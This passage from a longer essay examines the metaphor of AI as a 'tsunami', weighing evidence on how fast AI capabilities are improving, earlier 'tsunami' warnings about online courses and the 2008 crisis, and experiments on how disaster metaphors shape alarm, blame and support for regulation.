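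The same progress can sound like a tsunami when it is reported as a doubling time. The length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. But doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27 × log₁₀ 2, or about 0.08, which is roughly 2 percentage points for a model that succeeds 60% of the time. A doubling every 2.7 months therefore amounts to a gain of about 9 points a year. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report success rates because, when success barely declines with task length, a tiny improvement can produce an extremely short doubling time.

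They think the contrast with METR's data may come from the type of task. A program has to work, while a manager can often use a memo that is only adequate. But occupation alone cannot explain the contrast, because β was only −0.29 for computer and mathematical jobs. Another possible reason is that every example had to include all the information the model needed, and answers could be no longer than about 700 words. This rules out work that involves opening files, using other software or going back and forth with colleagues, where a model might fail more often as a task gets longer.

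The newest models in the data are from autumn 2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since. Mertens and colleagues describe their projection for 2030 as an upper bound, because they expect limits on computing power to slow progress. Progress could also speed up, because developers now use AI to help build new models.

For jobs that involve text, these results fit Moravec's flood better than Georgieva's tsunami. Workers and governments probably have several years to prepare, but retraining for another desk job may not help for long. The researchers measured what AI can do, not when employers will use it. If many employers wait until AI is, say, 95% reliable and then adopt it at about the same time, gradual improvement could still cause sudden job losses. The researchers also did not test dangers such as AI agents that break into computers, so they have not refuted Amodei's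 tsunami warning, which covered much more than employment.

### What followed two earlier tsunamis

#### Online courses

In 2012 John Hennessy, then president of Stanford University, told *The New Yorker* that technology was about to change higher education dramatically, saying "There's a tsunami coming." Rosenberger's *John L. Hennessy on ‘the Coming Tsunami in Educational Technology’* reports that in a talk entitled "The Coming Tsunami in Educational Technology" he predicted that the lecture hall would go the way of the printed newspaper and the record shop. Watters's *Unbundling and Unmooring* quotes him as saying that he could not tell how the wave would break but that he wanted "to try to surf it". He evidently saw an opportunity as well as a danger.

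Commentators took him to mean massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone can join, usually for free. Jaschik (2015), in *Stanford president John L. Hennessy considers future of HE*, points out that Hennessy had never made this prediction about MOOCs alone. In 2014, according to Higher Ed Dive, he still expected the tsunami and thought people were seeing only the first ripples. A year later, he gave a lecture to hundreds of college presidents without using the word "tsunami". He told them that nothing was deeply broken in higher education, and that MOOCs were cheap because they involved no personal interaction, which also made them "very limited".

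*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) examined six years of data on the courses that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered on the edX platform. Learners registered 12.67 million times, but in 52% of cases they never opened the course. The number of new learners peaked at 1.1 million in 2015–16 and was about half that in each of the next two years. Of the people who joined in the first year, 38% took another course in the second, but only about 10% of those who joined in 2016–17 came back. The companies behind MOOCs turned to the much older business of helping universities sell online master's degrees to professionals.

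Hennessy was well informed and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but the change was much slower and smaller than the tsunami comparison suggested. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente conclude that existing institutions usually domesticate new educational technology instead of giving way to it. The comparison makes this hard to foresee, because a coastal town cannot absorb a tsunami and put it to use.

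#### The financial crisis

Alan Greenspan, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, used "tsunami" to describe the financial crisis after it had begun. On 23 October 2008, at the height of the crisis, he told a committee of the House of Representatives that the country was in the middle of a "once-in-a century credit tsunami".

The causes that Greenspan himself gives in *Testimony of Dr. Alan Greenspan* (Greenspan, 2008) are all decisions that people could have made differently, not natural events like an earthquake. Investors around the world wanted to buy securities made out of subprime mortgages, which are home loans to risky borrowers. Credit rating agencies rated these securities far too highly. Lenders could sell the loans on so quickly that they had little reason to check whether borrowers could repay them. Banks' risk models generally relied on data from the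 previous two decades, when conditions had been unusually good.

The committee did not accept that the crisis was like a natural disaster. Its chairman, Henry Waxman, said that regulators could have prevented it, and other members accused Greenspan and two fellow witnesses of dodging responsibility. CNNMoney's *Greenspan* (2008) reports that Greenspan then admitted he had been wrong to presume that lenders would protect their own finances better than regulators could.

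In January 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official inquiry into the crisis, rejected the comparison. It concluded that the crisis was avoidable and was the result of human action and inaction, "not of Mother Nature". It blamed the Federal Reserve in particular, as the one body that could have set prudent standards for mortgages, and named Greenspan among those who had championed letting financial companies police themselves. According to RTTNews, three commissioners disagreed, saying that blaming a lack of regulation was too simplistic and faulting the majority for ignoring what had happened in Europe.

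Greenspan's comparison was about right on the scale of the damage but wrong about where it came from, while Hennessy's was wrong about speed. Two cases cannot show how often such warnings come true, especially as people tend to remember the embarrassing ones. They do suggest checking how fast AI is really advancing, and who is causing it, when judging Amodei's tsunami comparison.

### The people who warn about the wave also help to make it

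Frank Landymore, a writer for the technology site Futurism, argued in *Anthropic CEO Warns of “Tsunami” on Horizon* that if a tsunami is coming, Anthropic "has a major hand in it". The company had just released Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, and investors reacted by selling shares in software companies, which lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value. Landymore also argued that predictions like Amodei's encourage fatalism, because they suggest that AI will inevitably improve. Noonan was similarly suspicious of the heads of AI companies, who in her view are good at "the warning that offloads responsibility".

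A person who warns others of a tsunami has not caused it and deserves only thanks. Someone who compares AI to a tsunami takes on that role, whether or not they mean to, and an AI company's chief executive is not entitled to it. Researchers have studied whether such comparisons actually lead listeners to blame developers less, but they used other kinds of disaster.

In *FROM THE PAGE* (Suleyman, 2025), Suleyman partly defends people who create technologies. He writes that, decades later, the designers of the atomic bomb could no more prevent a nuclear war than Henry Ford could prevent a car crash. Inventors do lose control over how others use their inventions, but Ford could decide what sort of car to build, and AI companies are still deciding what to build next.

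Amodei told Kamath that warning about risks "is not in our commercial interest" and that calling one's own products dangerous is not effective marketing. He asked people to judge Anthropic by what it does. He said the company held back an early version of its model Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, for fear of starting an arms race. He also said it has called for regulation when all the other companies and the US administration opposed it. When Kamath suggested that such rules might protect large companies from new competitors, Amodei pointed to SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported. It requires AI companies to disclose the safety tests they have run, and exempts those with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

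This is a good reply to the charge that he is only trying to keep competitors out, but it is less convincing on whether warnings are bad for business. In the tsunami passage, Amodei said that AI carries risks and that it will soon match human intelligence, and the second statement is also a claim about how good his company's products will be. The regulation he described to Kamath would not slow the technology down, so supporting it hurts Anthropic less than a limit on development would. His own test also counts against him in one respect. Landymore notes that, in the week of the interview, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train or release a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards.

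Amodei's story of the 2022 model does not fit the tsunami analogy. He estimated that holding Claude back had probably gained the world a few months, until another company released a chatbot and Anthropic followed. One company could therefore delay the wave briefly, and several acting together or under the same law could presumably delay it for longer. By Amodei's count, SB 53 applies to Anthropic and three or four others, so a government seeking a delay would have few companies to talk to.

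## Experiments on waves, floods and landslides

Comparing AI to a tsunami might make people more afraid of it, make them want a barrier against it, or have no effect. Experiments on economic crises, immigration and disease give some idea of which is most likely, although nearly all of them used milder words than "tsunami".

### A landslide in the economy

It is fairly common to compare a financial crisis to a natural disaster, as Greenspan did. In *The landslide's conceptualizing economic decline and its framing effect*, Zhang and Yang (2023) searched a large collection of Chinese texts for the names of 22 kinds of disaster and examined the ten most common in detail. Writers had used five of the ten to describe economic decline.

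| Word | All uses | Metaphorical uses | Uses about economic trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landslide | 3,763 | 2,013 | 1,372 |
| Tsunami | 1,592 | 128 | 60 |
| Flood | 10,615 | 269 | 17 |
| Earthquake | 12,515 | 106 | 16 |
| Debris flow | 1,473 | 6 | 3 |

More than half of the uses of "landslide" were metaphorical, compared with 8% for "tsunami". Chinese writers seem to mention an economic landslide about as casually as English speakers say that sales have plunged. Disaster words were not always negative, since "volcano" could refer to opportunities in the stock market as well as risks.

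Zhang and Yang then tested the landslide metaphor on 416 Chinese adults. One group of 207 read a short literal description of an economic crisis, and the other 209 read the same description with landslide wording. Everyone answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Two of them, about worry and factory closures, measure alarm, and the third, about saving, measures caution. The last column gives effect sizes calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

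| Question | Literal | Landslide | p | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will you save more? | 3.81 | 3.93 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Will you worry about your finances? | 3.80 | 3.92 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Will factories close? | 3.50 | 3.58 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, yet the paper's abstract says that the landslide wording "exerted a notable influence" on people's opinions and judgments. Zhang and Yang argue that the wording had a weak effect, and all three averages did differ in the direction they expected. But three small differences in the same direction are not much better evidence than one here, because the same people answered all three questions, and someone who worries about money will probably also plan to save.

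By the sample-size formula given earlier, reliably detecting an effect of 0.13 takes about 900 people per group, more than four times as many as Zhang and Yang had. An experiment the size of theirs would detect a true effect of 0.13 only about a quarter of the time. Their result on saving is compatible with no effect and with an effect of about 0.3.

The result also calls for caution because the two groups differed in age. The people who read the literal version were 31.8 years old on average, and those who read the landslide version were 28.5. Random assignment would produce such a large gap far less than once in a thousand experiments, so something may have gone wrong with the assignment or with the removal of participants. The gap matters because younger and older people may well differ in how much they plan to save.

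Zhang and Yang chose the most common metaphor, which may also have weakened the effect, because readers who see a phrase every day may no longer picture falling earth. A financial "tsunami" is rarer in Chinese and might have had more effect, but they did not test it.

### A flood of immigrants and a wall to stop it

The researchers in the Addison experiments expected people who read about crime as a beast to want somebody to catch it. Jimenez, Arndt and Landau (2021) applied the same reasoning to water in *Walls Block Waves*. They reasoned that because people stop floods with walls, dams and levees, describing immigration as a flood should make a wall between the United States and Mexico look more effective. More generally, they expected people to prefer the remedy that fits the image. They cite an earlier study in which people who had read about depression as being "low" preferred a drug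 that "lifts you up" to an equivalent drug described literally.

The researchers began with 4,067 tweets. Water words such as "flood", "wave" and "surge" described immigrants in 1.91% of tweets with #BuildTheWall (only about 26 tweets) and 0.60% of those with #DeportThemAll (about 8), the two hashtags that opposed immigration, and in none of those with #NoWall. The difference was statistically significant, but it cannot show that the metaphor made anyone want a wall, because people who already wanted one may have found the metaphor useful.

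The researchers ran two identical experiments in early 2019, while American politicians were arguing about whether to pay for a border wall. The first had 363 participants and the second 374, not counting people who failed an attention check or did not finish. Everyone read an opinion piece that partly blamed illegal immigrants for a weak economy. In one version immigrants "come into our nation", and in the other they "flood into our nation". Participants then rated their support for a wall, how well it would deter illegal immigration, and how safe it would make them feel. The researchers averaged these answers into a score from 1 to 7.

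Across the two experiments, the metaphor made no significant difference to support for the wall (p = 0.57). A difference appeared only when the researchers adjusted for participants' conservatism and support for Donald Trump. Average support for the wall was then 3.22 with the flood version and 3.01 with the literal version (p = 0.01), an effect size of about 0.10.

Such an adjustment can help reveal a small effect. Support for Trump correlated with support for the wall at 0.84, so it accounted for about 70% of the variation in answers about the wall (0.84² = 0.71). Removing that variation leaves the answers about half as spread out (√(1 − 0.71) = 0.54), which makes a small difference between the groups easier to see.

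However, the adjustment is valid only if the text did not affect people's answers about politics, and participants answered the political questions after reading it. In the second experiment, those who had read the flood version supported Trump less (2.03 against 2.38 on a five-point scale, p = 0.03). If the groups differed by chance, it was right to adjust for the difference. But if the flood language put some readers off both Trump and the wall, comparing people with equal support for Trump would make the metaphor look more persuasive than it was. Chance is more likely, since there was no such gap in the first experiment. Asking about politics before people read the text would have avoided the problem.

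The adjustment was also not originally planned for the first experiment, where the adjusted result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08). The same analysis showed a significant difference in the second experiment (p = 0.04), which makes the finding more credible, though it is still fragile.

The results also do not show that people supported a wall because walls hold back floods. Both versions of the text mentioned the wall, and the flood version called it "a levee against the incoming floodwaters", so readers did not have to make the connection themselves. Jimenez and colleagues note that they did not ask about other ways of reducing immigration, such as issuing fewer visas. If the flood wording had raised support for those just as much, it would have made people more restrictive in general rather than more drawn to a wall.

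A wall can also fit images other than a flood. Brown, Keefer and colleagues predicted in *Is the Cure a Wall?* that describing immigration as a disease would increase support for restrictive policies. If a flood and an infection both suggest keeping people out, readers' support for doing so is weak evidence of which image they had in mind.

The flood wording did not seem to increase alarm. In a pilot study with 302 people, it made no significant difference to how serious a problem they thought illegal immigration was, how they felt about illegal immigrants, or how many they thought crossed the border each day. But a study of that size could easily miss an effect size below about 0.3.

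Later writers tend to leave out these qualifications. *When People are Floods* (2025), for example, cites the experiments as evidence that exposure to water metaphors increases support for a border wall, without mentioning that the increase appeared only after an adjustment.

#### Changing a single word

*Linguistic Metaphors Shape Attitudes towards Immigration* reports a simpler test. Participants read about a growing number of immigrants in one town, described at the beginning as an "increase", a "boost", an "invasion" or a "flood". Their attitudes to the change and their predictions about the local economy differed significantly depending on this one word, enough to close much of the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

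This effect is larger than the one Jimenez and colleagues found. But "boost" has positive associations and "invasion" has negative ones, so the four words could produce an overall difference even if "flood" and "increase" had the same effect. The researchers' further analyses suggested that these associations did not fully explain the difference. As with "monster" wildfires, a fairer test would use an equally strong literal phrase, such as "an unmanageable increase".

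More extreme language can have the opposite effect. In the *Animals vs. Armies* experiments, obviously inflammatory metaphors for immigrants made people *less* supportive of hostile immigration policies than literal wording did. The paper suggests that readers noticed, examined and rejected these metaphors. Readers may hardly notice "flood" because it is so common in writing about immigration, but "tsunami" is harder to miss. A speaker who uses the more dramatic word may therefore get more attention but also more resistance.

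### Waves and wildfires in the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had an unusual chance to test metaphors on people who were living through the danger. One online experiment with 737 people compared "wave", already the ordinary word for a rise in infections, with other wording. Some participants read about "a new wave of coronavirus" and how vaccination could hold back its onslaught. Others read that vaccination could put out the flames of a new outbreak. These metaphors reduced fear and anxiety about the virus, but only among vaccinated people, and they did not change more deliberate judgments such as estimates of likelihood.

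People who were already vaccinated may have been reassured to read that vaccines would hold back the wave. If so, the effect came from combining the metaphor with a remedy they already had. Nobody could offer the same reassurance about AI, because there is no equivalent of a vaccine against it.

*COVID-19 as WATER?* argues that water metaphors mobilise people to prevent infection more effectively than war metaphors, and that calling quarantine a "life raft" might make it easier to bear. It bases these claims on an analysis of texts, not an experiment. It makes an exception for regions prone to floods and tsunamis, where it says people are more likely to see water as something to fight.

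*Audience Perceptions of COVID-19 Metaphors* (2022) asked 216 people in Germany, Italy and the Netherlands how well nine metaphors and a literal description fitted the pandemic. The flood metaphor, in which people were almost drowning and needed to raise the dykes, scored below the average for all ten descriptions. Only the literal description and the comparisons with sailing a ship or learning a new dance scored above that average. Italians found the flood more fitting than the Germans and the Dutch did, even though the Dutch are more familiar with dykes than most people. The study did not measure whether the metaphors made people more careful.

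#### Fire against war

One of the most relevant pandemic experiments tested a metaphor of fire, which, like a flood, is a natural hazard that spreads. *Not Soldiers but Fire-fighters* (2021) discussed alternatives to the war metaphors common early in the pandemic, including the fire metaphor in its title. In *Fighting Fire or Fighting War*, Tao, Kim and colleagues then compared the two metaphors in an experiment with 551 American adults, who read a news story that described COVID-19 as a war, as a wildfire or literally.

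The war story had little advantage over the literal one. Compared with the wildfire story, it produced more positive emotions and a stronger sense of threat. Both were associated with greater willingness to take precautions, so the war story's effect on willingness was only indirect. The results give no reason to think that a natural disaster is a better image than a war for making people careful.

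Tao and colleagues also tested whether people are more willing to follow advice that matches the metaphor. Some stories described the recommended precautions in terms that fit the metaphor, and others did not. People were no more willing to follow the advice when it matched, whichever metaphor they had read. The experiment divided 551 people among six kinds of story, so it could have missed a small effect, but it is still a more direct test than asking only about a wall.

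Roberts and Bolognesi (2024), in *The Influence of Metaphorical Framing on Emotions and Reasoning*, found some support for the idea that metaphors affect which remedies people propose. They described the pandemic as either a battle or a journey and asked people how to stop the virus from spreading. The battle version put readers in a worse mood than the journey version and may have led them to suggest more restrictive measures, but it did not change what they thought other people were feeling. The experiment did not include a description without a metaphor for comparison.

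Some results have disappeared when researchers repeated the experiment. In the first study in *Well-being in the time of COVID-19*, 426 people read either about fighting a war on the virus or about the possibility of change. Those who read the war version felt less able to cope, and people who felt less able to cope were less willing to take precautions. In a second study with 702 people, the difference between the two messages did not reappear. People who read either message felt more capable than those who read nothing.

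### Warnings about heat

All these experiments used natural disasters to describe something else, but official weather warnings show how people interpret dramatic wording about real natural hazards. Tang (2021), in *'Amber Alert' or 'Heatwave Warning'*, studied British warnings of extreme heat and cold, which use numbers and colours to indicate how serious the risk is. Tang analysed the language of media reports about these warnings and then discussed typical examples with focus groups.

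The study shows that people interpret a warning by combining its wording with what they already know about the weather, but it was not an experiment, so it can't measure how much a particular word changes anyone's behaviour. Tang found that people think of risk in degrees, which is how the official levels present it. A word such as "tsunami" fits poorly into such a scale. A forecaster can raise a warning from yellow to amber, but a speaker who has already compared AI to a tsunami has no obvious way to say that the danger has become somewhat greater.

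Naming heatwaves, as forecasters name storms, is another way to make warnings more dramatic. *Should the UK name heatwaves like storms?*, from the University of Leeds, describes online experiments in which 2,152 people in England and 1,981 in Italy imagined receiving a heat warning the following summer. Participants found "Lucifer" scarier than "Arnold", but naming a heatwave had only a very small effect on how risky they thought it was. The researchers detected no effect on the precautions people intended to take.

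In *Effects of naming heatwaves on risk perception and protective behaviour*, Sprengholz, Bruckmann and Wolstein (2025) told 272 older adults in Germany about an approaching heatwave, with or without a name. The researchers had expected the name to make people more careful, but those who read about the named heatwave thought it was less risky and were less inclined to cool their homes in preparation.

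The experiments on naming heatwaves in England and Italy suggest that making a warning more memorable is not enough to make people act on it. They asked about alarm and caution separately, as tests of hazard analogies should, and had much larger samples than most studies of metaphor. However, a name is not a metaphor, and a friendly name may make a heatwave seem harmless.

### Experiments that nobody seems to have done

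Writers on population ageing often call it a "silver tsunami". Kriebernegg and Kainradl (2024), in *Silver Tsunamis, Gray Tides, and Dead Wood*, criticise the phrase as ageist and argue that it can hide other problems, such as social inequality. *Words and Language Matter*, which advises on language about older people in health care, recommends "ageing population" instead. These objections are reasonable, but they do not measure how the phrase affects readers.

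No published experiment appears to compare "silver tsunami" with a plain description. Busso, Volmert and Kendall-Taylor (2019) probably came closest in *Reframing Aging*. They assigned 767 Americans to read different messages and then measured their unconscious bias against older people. They tested ways of presenting ageing in general, not the wave metaphor.

There also seems to be no experiment that compares calling a new technology a tsunami or a wave with describing it literally. Researchers have tested "wave" for the pandemic, as described above, but apparently not "tsunami". The difference matters because "tsunami" is much more clearly negative, whereas readers need the rest of the sentence to tell whether a wave is welcome. Making Science Public's *Floods and fires*, for example, reports that people spoke of a "wave of solidarity" after the 2024 floods in Valencia.

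### Alarm, barriers or neither

No experiment described here shows that water metaphors alarm people more than literal wording does. Describing immigrants as a flood did not change how serious people thought the problem was, and describing coronavirus as a wave made some people less afraid. The landslide metaphor, which is not strictly about water, had no detectable effect either. These studies cannot rule out a small increase in alarm, but an effect as large as those of hostile wording about Hurricane Lee would probably have shown up in at least some of them.

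There is slightly better evidence that describing something as a flood makes people want a barrier, but it comes mainly from two experiments in which the effect was small and depended on a statistical adjustment. Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to AI. Readers in 2019 already knew about a proposed wall, and they read that it would work like a levee. Somebody who hears AI described as a flood has no such structure in mind and might think of a law, a pause in development or a retraining programme.

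Most people expect to run from a tsunami, so the comparison may not make them think of a barrier. Researchers could test this by giving people the same facts about AI, described as a flood, a tsunami or a rapid change, and then asking them separately about limits on development and help for people who lose their jobs.

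## Whether a comparison with nature removes blame and the sense of control

The image of AI as a tsunami has no obvious place for the companies that build it. This is naturalisation, or presenting something that people make and decide on as if it were a force of nature. Critics fear that listeners will forget who is responsible for the technology, conclude that nobody can stop it, and plan how to live with the damage instead of preventing it.

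The objection combines three claims, about blame, inevitability and support for rules. Each needs its own evidence, because a person can accept one without the others. For example, someone may blame AI companies and still think nothing will stop them, and governments regulate coastal building even though nobody is to blame for hurricanes.

### The pandemic as storm, tsunami and wave

Kremer and Felgenhauer (2022) argue against naturalisation in *Reasoning COVID-19*, a study of how German media wrote about the pandemic. They say that calling an event natural implies that it comes from outside human society, follows only its own laws and is beyond anyone's control. The public may then pay less attention to the people and institutions responsible.

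Comparing a pandemic to a storm is open to objection even though viruses are natural, because the two differ in ways that matter for policy. A "perfect storm" is short and happens whatever people do, whereas a pandemic can last for years and depends partly on everyday habits. People who expect a storm have little reason to keep up a dull routine for months. Kremer and Felgenhauer quote a similar complaint by Brandt and Botelho, who wrote in 2020 that such language makes public health seem "reactive rather than proactive". Brandt and Botelho thought the phrase suggested randomness and could undermine efforts to deal with future outbreaks.

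The German texts support this argument only in part, because the words most open to the criticism were among the least used. Kremer and Felgenhauer searched 89,276 sentences from newspapers, tabloids and private websites. They found that "wave" was a productive metaphor but "storm" was not, and they dropped "tsunami" because there was too little material.

Other terms for natural disasters, such as "hotspot" and "epicentre", often appeared alongside demands for action. For example, when Bavaria's interior minister said that the town of Mitterteich had to be considered a hotspot, the newspaper report described a curfew as an obvious measure. The study did not test how readers reacted, but it shows that the language of natural disaster was compatible with curfews and closed borders.

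### Bankers and the weather

Comparisons with nature are convenient for people who face blame. In January 2010 Lloyd Blankfein, then head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, appeared before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) and likened the crisis to a bad hurricane season. The commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, replied that the crisis was due to "acts of men and women". Rohrer and Vignone explain that if the crisis had been as unforeseeable as Blankfein implied, there would have been less reason to blame bankers or regulate them more closely.

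Other bankers used similar language. Four heads of British banks testified to a House of Commons committee in 2009. Tourish and Hargie found in *Metaphors of failure and the failures of metaphor* that these bankers sometimes presented themselves as passive observers. *Naturalizing, normalizing and neutralizing* (2023) describes how staff at six Nordic banks drew on nature, folk tales and food, among other things, to explain what their banks had done before the crisis.

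These studies show who uses such comparisons, but not whether listeners believe them. Angelides immediately rejected the comparison to a hurricane, as an earlier committee had rejected Greenspan's comparison to a tsunami. In its conclusions, the FCIC ruled out both Mother Nature and "computer models gone haywire" as causes, so it did not let bankers blame their technology either. But members of an official inquiry have staff, documents and good reason to be suspicious, so an ordinary listener may be easier to persuade.

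### The same harm from people and from nature

Several experiments have tested whether people judge a harm differently when they think nature caused it. *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments on how people judge hazards. In one comparison, whose wording Siegrist (2018) gives, everybody read that a large amount of oil had leaked into the sea and killed more than 1,200 birds. In one version the oil came from an oil platform, and in the other it seeped naturally through cracks in the seabed. People judged the same outcome more negatively when humans had caused it.

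The difference seems to come from how the event makes people feel, since their feelings statistically accounted for all of it. Siegrist and Sütterlin also gave participants identical risk information about nuclear and solar power, and the participants judged nuclear power more negatively. They seem to have interpreted the information based on feelings they already had.

Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011) compared ten pairs of harms in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*. Both harms in a pair had the same outcome, but one had a mainly natural cause and the other a mainly artificial one. They asked 185 people, mostly students, which version was scarier and which they would prefer if they had to suffer one. Another 91 people said which version outraged them more and in which the perpetrator was more responsible.

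The table shows four of the pairs. In each cell, the first number is how many people chose the artificial version and the second is how many chose the natural one. The rest had no preference or did not answer.

| Outcome | Artificial or natural cause | Scarier | Preferred | More outrage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation of a town | Power plant accident or volcano | 112 / 26 | 9 / 115 | 74 / 2 |
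| Deaths of 30 elderly people | Carbon monoxide or heatwave | 148 / 16 | 31 / 79 | 61 / 8 |
| Puncture wound | Stabbing or dog bite | 140 / 21 | 26 / 114 | 59 / 8 |
| Electrical burns | Power line or lightning | 27 / 127 | 28 / 86 | 55 / 16 |

In all ten pairs, more people preferred the natural version to the artificial one. People found the artificial version scarier in eight pairs and held the perpetrator more responsible for it in nine. Of the 185 people, 97 had a statistically reliable preference for natural harms across the pairs, and none had one for artificial harms.

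Lightning was an exception. Far more people found it scarier than a fallen power line, but the power line still caused more outrage. If metaphors work the same way, comparing AI to a violent natural event might alarm an audience while making them less angry at the companies involved.

Older research also found that people are more concerned about man-made hazards than natural ones. CARISMAND's *Man-made hazards provoke higher levels of concern compared to natural hazards* (2018), a summary of disaster research, attributes this to man-made hazards' high scores on dread and unfamiliarity. It also cites a 1992 study by Brun, which found that people judge man-made disasters mainly by dread and casualties.

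These findings support the critics' claim about blame, but they also suggest that comparisons with nature could fail to alarm people as intended. If describing AI as a tsunami makes it seem more natural, people may fear it less as well as blame its developers less. Someone who wants to frighten an audience might do better to say that a few companies are building something they do not know how to control.

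However, the image itself also evokes feelings. A tsunami alarms most people more than a natural oil seep does, and Siegrist and Sütterlin's results suggest that such feelings matter more than the cause itself. Comparing AI to a tsunami could therefore raise alarm because people dread the wave, lower it by making AI seem natural, or do some of both.

It is also doubtful that a metaphor can make people see a technology as natural. These experiments compared causes that were actually natural, such as lightning, with ones that were not, such as a power line. None described a power plant accident as if it were a volcanic eruption. *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature* suggests that people who idealise nature may be more lenient towards natural hazards and harsher towards those caused by interfering with it. They are unlikely to extend this leniency to a data centre just because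 someone calls AI a wave.

### Paying, helping and regulating

*The effect of varying the causes of environmental problems on stated WTP* (willingness to pay), by Bulte, Gerking and colleagues, reports a field experiment in the Netherlands. People said they would pay significantly more to correct problems caused by humans than problems caused by nature, a difference economists call the outrage effect.

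People who give money to victims seem to do the opposite. In the first study in Zagefka, Noor and colleagues' *Donating to disaster victims*, 76 people read about an invented flood on an island. According to Jarrett's (2011) *Why are we less willing to help the victims of man-made disaster?*, one version implied that the island's dams were badly built, and the other blamed an unusually intense storm. Overall, the research found that people were more willing to donate to victims of natural disasters. Participants thought that victims of man-made disasters were more responsible for their situation and did less to help themselves.

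People may therefore be keener to fix the underlying problem when its cause is human, and kinder to its victims when the cause is natural. If this applied to metaphors, comparing AI to a tsunami would increase sympathy for people who lose their jobs and reduce interest in regulating the companies. This is roughly what critics mean when they say that naturalisation turns attention from prevention to coping. But it is a guess based on two very different studies, neither of which used a metaphor.

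Shreedhar and Mourato (2020) ran the closest test of support for rules in *Linking Human Destruction of Nature to COVID-19 Increases Support for Wildlife Conservation*. They randomly assigned 1,081 people in Britain to read one of four invented news articles. The first said that the coronavirus may have jumped from wild animals to people at a market. The second added that humans had made this more likely by destroying nature. The third also mentioned the theory that the virus came from a laboratory. The fourth, the control, was about a Scottish monument.

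Participants then rated their support for stricter regulation of the wildlife trade, a ban on most of it, and a tax on red and processed meat. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support for the three policies was 3.79 in the control group, 3.86 among those who had read only about animals, and 3.99 among those who had also read about the human cause. Adding the human cause raised support by 0.13 points (effect size about 0.17, p = 0.04). People who had read about the human cause also agreed slightly more that companies and governments had a responsibility to prevent wildlife extinction (4.56, compared with 4.45 among those who had read only about animals).

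This fits the critics' view that people want more rules when they know humans are responsible. But the version with the human cause was 73 words longer and gave readers an extra argument for protecting wildlife. That argument, rather than blame, may explain their greater support. The article did not reliably change how much people donated to conservation charities or how they intended to behave.

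The experiment also provided no evidence that a natural explanation reduces support for rules. If anything, people who read only about animals favoured the policies slightly more than those who read about the monument. Leaving the people responsible out of an account may not reduce support, though it may miss a chance to increase it.

### Inevitability in the debate about AI

Politicians sometimes use the idea that AI is unstoppable to reject limits on it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found that people from the technology industry often described AI development as unavoidable, and that senators did too. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator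 Richard Blumenthal said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

Leach argues that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to dismiss a pause. Blumenthal may have believed AI was inevitable, but he also compared it to a gold rush and complained that there were no rules and few law enforcers to prevent crimes. Someone can therefore think a technology will arrive anyway and still want to regulate how it does. Leach also suggests that senators took the idea from the industry, but this is unclear. Senator Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, before Dally did at the third, although Booker may have picked it up elsewhere.

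Comparing AI to a genie or a gold rush suggests that it is unstoppable just as well as comparing it to a tsunami does, even though a gold rush consists entirely of people making choices. Avoiding comparisons with nature would therefore not remove the idea of inevitability from the debate. Leach's criticism of the idea itself is more useful. She points out that industry representatives described AI as inevitable while also warning that anything beyond light regulation might hold it back. If the warning is true, governments have more control than the word "inevitable" implies.

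According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), presenting AI's course as predetermined narrows the range of policies that people consider. But believing that AI is inevitable does not by itself determine what someone thinks of regulation. The groups that the paper criticises for presenting AI this way draw very different conclusions. People worried about human extinction want centralised control of AI, those who want faster progress reject regulation, and some critical scholars think reform is futile.

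Few experiments address this question. The closest is a series of studies by Pierce Veitch, Scott Claessens and Jim Everett, summarised in the conference programme *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (EASP, 2026). The studies tested warnings about rival groups' AI development, like those governments use when they describe AI as a geopolitical race. Such warnings resemble claims of inevitability because they imply that powerful AI will arrive whatever one's own country decides.

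In two studies with a total of 762 people, the warnings made participants feel more threatened but did not increase their explicit support for deregulation. In another study, with 595 people, similar warnings made participants more willing to accept regulations being revoked. This is worrying for supporters of regulation, because a government that wants to weaken the rules may only need the public to tolerate it. But fear of a rival could explain the result even if participants didn't feel that AI was inevitable. Since a tsunami involves no rival, the result may not apply to that comparison.

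UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but did not meaningfully change their support for government responses such as retraining. In terms of the tsunami analogy, the experiment tested speed more than inevitability, since every forecast assumed that transformative AI would come. To test inevitability, researchers would also need to tell some people that society could decide not to build it.

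### Sea walls, builders and keepers

People who defend natural comparisons can reply that societies protect themselves against natural hazards by building sea walls, setting up warning systems, and requiring new buildings to withstand earthquakes. Manion and Evan, in *Natural and human-made disasters*, go further and argue that many disasters that begin with a flood or an earthquake are increasingly man-made, and therefore predictable and preventable.

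*Earthquakes, attributions, and psychopathology* reports how earthquake survivors in a rural community rated the causes of the damage, and who was to blame for it, on scales from 0 to 9. They rated nature much higher as a cause (7.5) than building firms (4.6) or the state (3.8). But they blamed building firms (5.6) about as much as nature (5.5), and the state only slightly less (4.9). If people still blame firms and the state after a real natural disaster, comparing a technology to one is unlikely to remove all blame from the people responsible for it.

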